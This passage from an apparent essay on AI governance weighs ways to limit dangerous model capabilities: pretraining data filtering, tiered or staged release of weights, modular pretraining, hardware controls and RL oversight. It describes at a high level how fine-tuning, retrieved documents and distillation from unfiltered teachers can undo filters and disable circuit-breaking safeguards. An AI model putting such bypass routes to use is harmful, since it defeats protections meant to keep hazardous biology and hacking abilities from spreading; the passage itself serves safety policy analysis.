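The mathematics fine-tune does little on its own because the facts are still missing, although a strong model might infer some of them from the general biology that the filter kept. O'Brien and colleagues' experiment with Wikipedia articles supports this only indirectly, because their models had no reasoning training.

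Good documents undo the effect of the filter, because the filtered model does better with them than the unfiltered model does from memory. Most of the filtered model's success with the documents comes from the reasoning fine-tune. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of safety methods, raises the same problem with online search tools, which can give a model the information its developer left out.

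The filter still helps when the documents are hard to find. If a project needs five right answers in a row, the model succeeds 19% of the time with good papers and about 0.01% of the time with poor ones. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a model can find the information with a search engine, a person could too, so the model may add little. That is partly right, but a novice may not understand the papers, and a reasoning model is good at explaining them.

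Circuit breaking was the defence that stopped O'Brien and colleagues' models from using documents, but fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles disabled it. The mathematics fine-tune would therefore probably disable it too, even if the person fine-tuning the model had no harmful purpose.

Fine-tuning on traces that cover biology and come from an unfiltered teacher can give the model the missing facts along with the reasoning. If an equally capable unfiltered model is already public, an attacker can use that one instead. A filter on one developer's model therefore protects most when that model is clearly better than every unfiltered alternative and other developers also filter their next models.

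### Withholding the weights or releasing them in stages

When filtering can't remove an ability, the developer's remaining option before release is to control who gets the weights. Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access. Small models for teaching would be open to everyone. More capable models for research and business might require users to register. The most capable models would be available only through a provider's servers, with identity checks and records of use. An independent body would assign each model to a tier, based mainly on tests of dangerous abilities, and a model's stated purpose could never move it to a less restricted tier. Özcan and colleagues also want openness to depend on demonstrated safety.

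A staged release moves the same model through levels of access over time. Casper and colleagues value this because the developer can still change its safeguards or plans before publishing the weights.

Sending the weights to vetted organisations gives much weaker control than hosting the model, because any of them could leak a copy. If 200 organisations receive the weights and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Only hosting gives real control over an ability that must not spread.

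Withholding weights is the one limit that works equally well for factual knowledge, hacking skills and general reasoning. It lasts until somebody else publishes the weights of a comparable model, which may take only months given how closely open-weight models now trail closed ones. If defenders don't use that time to prepare, the developer gives up the benefits of publishing and gets very little in return.

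A new training method could give developers an option between the two. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes adding small modules to a model, one for each sensitive subject. Text about virology, for example, always trains the virology module and only sometimes trains the rest of the network, so removing the module afterwards removes most of the model's virology ability. In tests, one training run produced five versions of a model at a fifth of the cost of filtering the data and training each version separately.

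A developer could use this method to publish the version without the virology module and host the full one for approved vaccine researchers. The reduced version resisted fine-tuning on roughly half a million tokens about as well as a filtered model did. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the ability, as with filtering. Also like filtering, the method can't limit general reasoning, because removing that would leave the model useless.

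### The case for limiting use instead

Critics of base-level limits can point out that a model's answer doesn't hurt anyone until someone acts on it. A person who wants to make a pathogen still needs materials and equipment. Controls such as DNA order screening also help against misuse of models that people have already downloaded, which changes to future training can't affect. Bengio and colleagues recommend several layers of protection because each has gaps, and the last layer they list is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

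This is a strong reason to fund such controls whatever developers do with their weights. How far the controls can replace limits on models depends on the harm. A government can regulate the limited number of companies that supply synthetic DNA. Software has millions of users who install patches late, so there is no equivalent place to stop an attack.

Gomes would build more of the control into hardware. Future chips could record large training runs in a way that outsiders can verify, and block large jobs that lack approval. This could help supervise frontier training, but it would do little about a run the size of s1, which could be done on a few dozen older chips without these features. Gomes acknowledges that existing hardware makes the transition difficult.

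### What restricting open weights would cost

Gomes also argues that restricting open weights could make the world less safe. Public cloud regions exist in 39 countries, and only 30 of those offer GPUs. Countries without them can't train their own large models, so downloading one is often the only way to run AI without depending on a foreign company. If governments block those downloads, he expects users to turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools and providers with less oversight.

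Outside safety research would also suffer. Casper and colleagues credit the release of R1 with letting independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. Hossain and colleagues were able to test 21 models for tampering only because they had the weights. If all strong models were closed, most evidence about their weaknesses would come from the companies that sell them.

The argument about concentrated power is convincing, and a regulator should count it as a real drawback. The evidence for displacement is weaker. Gomes relies mainly on chip smuggling, including a network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia GPUs, and on employees who use forbidden chatbots. These cases show that people get around restrictions, but they don't measure what happens when a developer withholds weights.

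The two sides' positions also overlap. Toh and Jain accept the benefits of open weights and would restrict only models at or near the frontier. They cite a 2024 US government review that found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor open models and act later. Most of the benefits Gomes describes, such as adapting a model to a local language, don't require the world's most capable model.

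Filtering a model's training data restricts openness much less than withholding its weights. Outsiders can still study or adapt almost everything in the model, and a legitimate virology group with its own data can train some of the missing knowledge back in. Supporters of open weights therefore have a good reason to want filtering to work, because a model with dangerous knowledge might otherwise not be released at all.

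### Large-scale RL as another place for limits

The growth of RL is a different reason to doubt that limits should target the base model. If a frontier developer spends as much compute on RL as on pretraining, and RL makes the model reliable over hundreds of steps, a rule that covers only pretraining leaves out half of the training compute. RL runs of that size also need large clusters, so the claim that post-training is cheap and hard to observe doesn't apply to them. A government could require developers to report these runs, test the model during training and keep hazardous tasks out of the training environments.

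An outsider's cheap fine-tune starts from whichever checkpoint the developer published. If that checkpoint has already been through a huge RL run, the outsider benefits from the run without paying for it. A limit on capability therefore has to cover everything the developer did before publication, including any mid-training and RL.

For example, if a developer filtered hacking guides out of its pretraining data but then trained the model with RL on thousands of simulated break-ins, the filter would achieve very little. The developer could leave the break-ins out of the RL run, or it could publish the checkpoint from before the run and keep the finished model on its own servers. Someone else could still run RL on the published checkpoint, but for long tasks they would have to build the training environments and pay for the computing, unless they could train it on traces from a model that had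 already learned those tasks.
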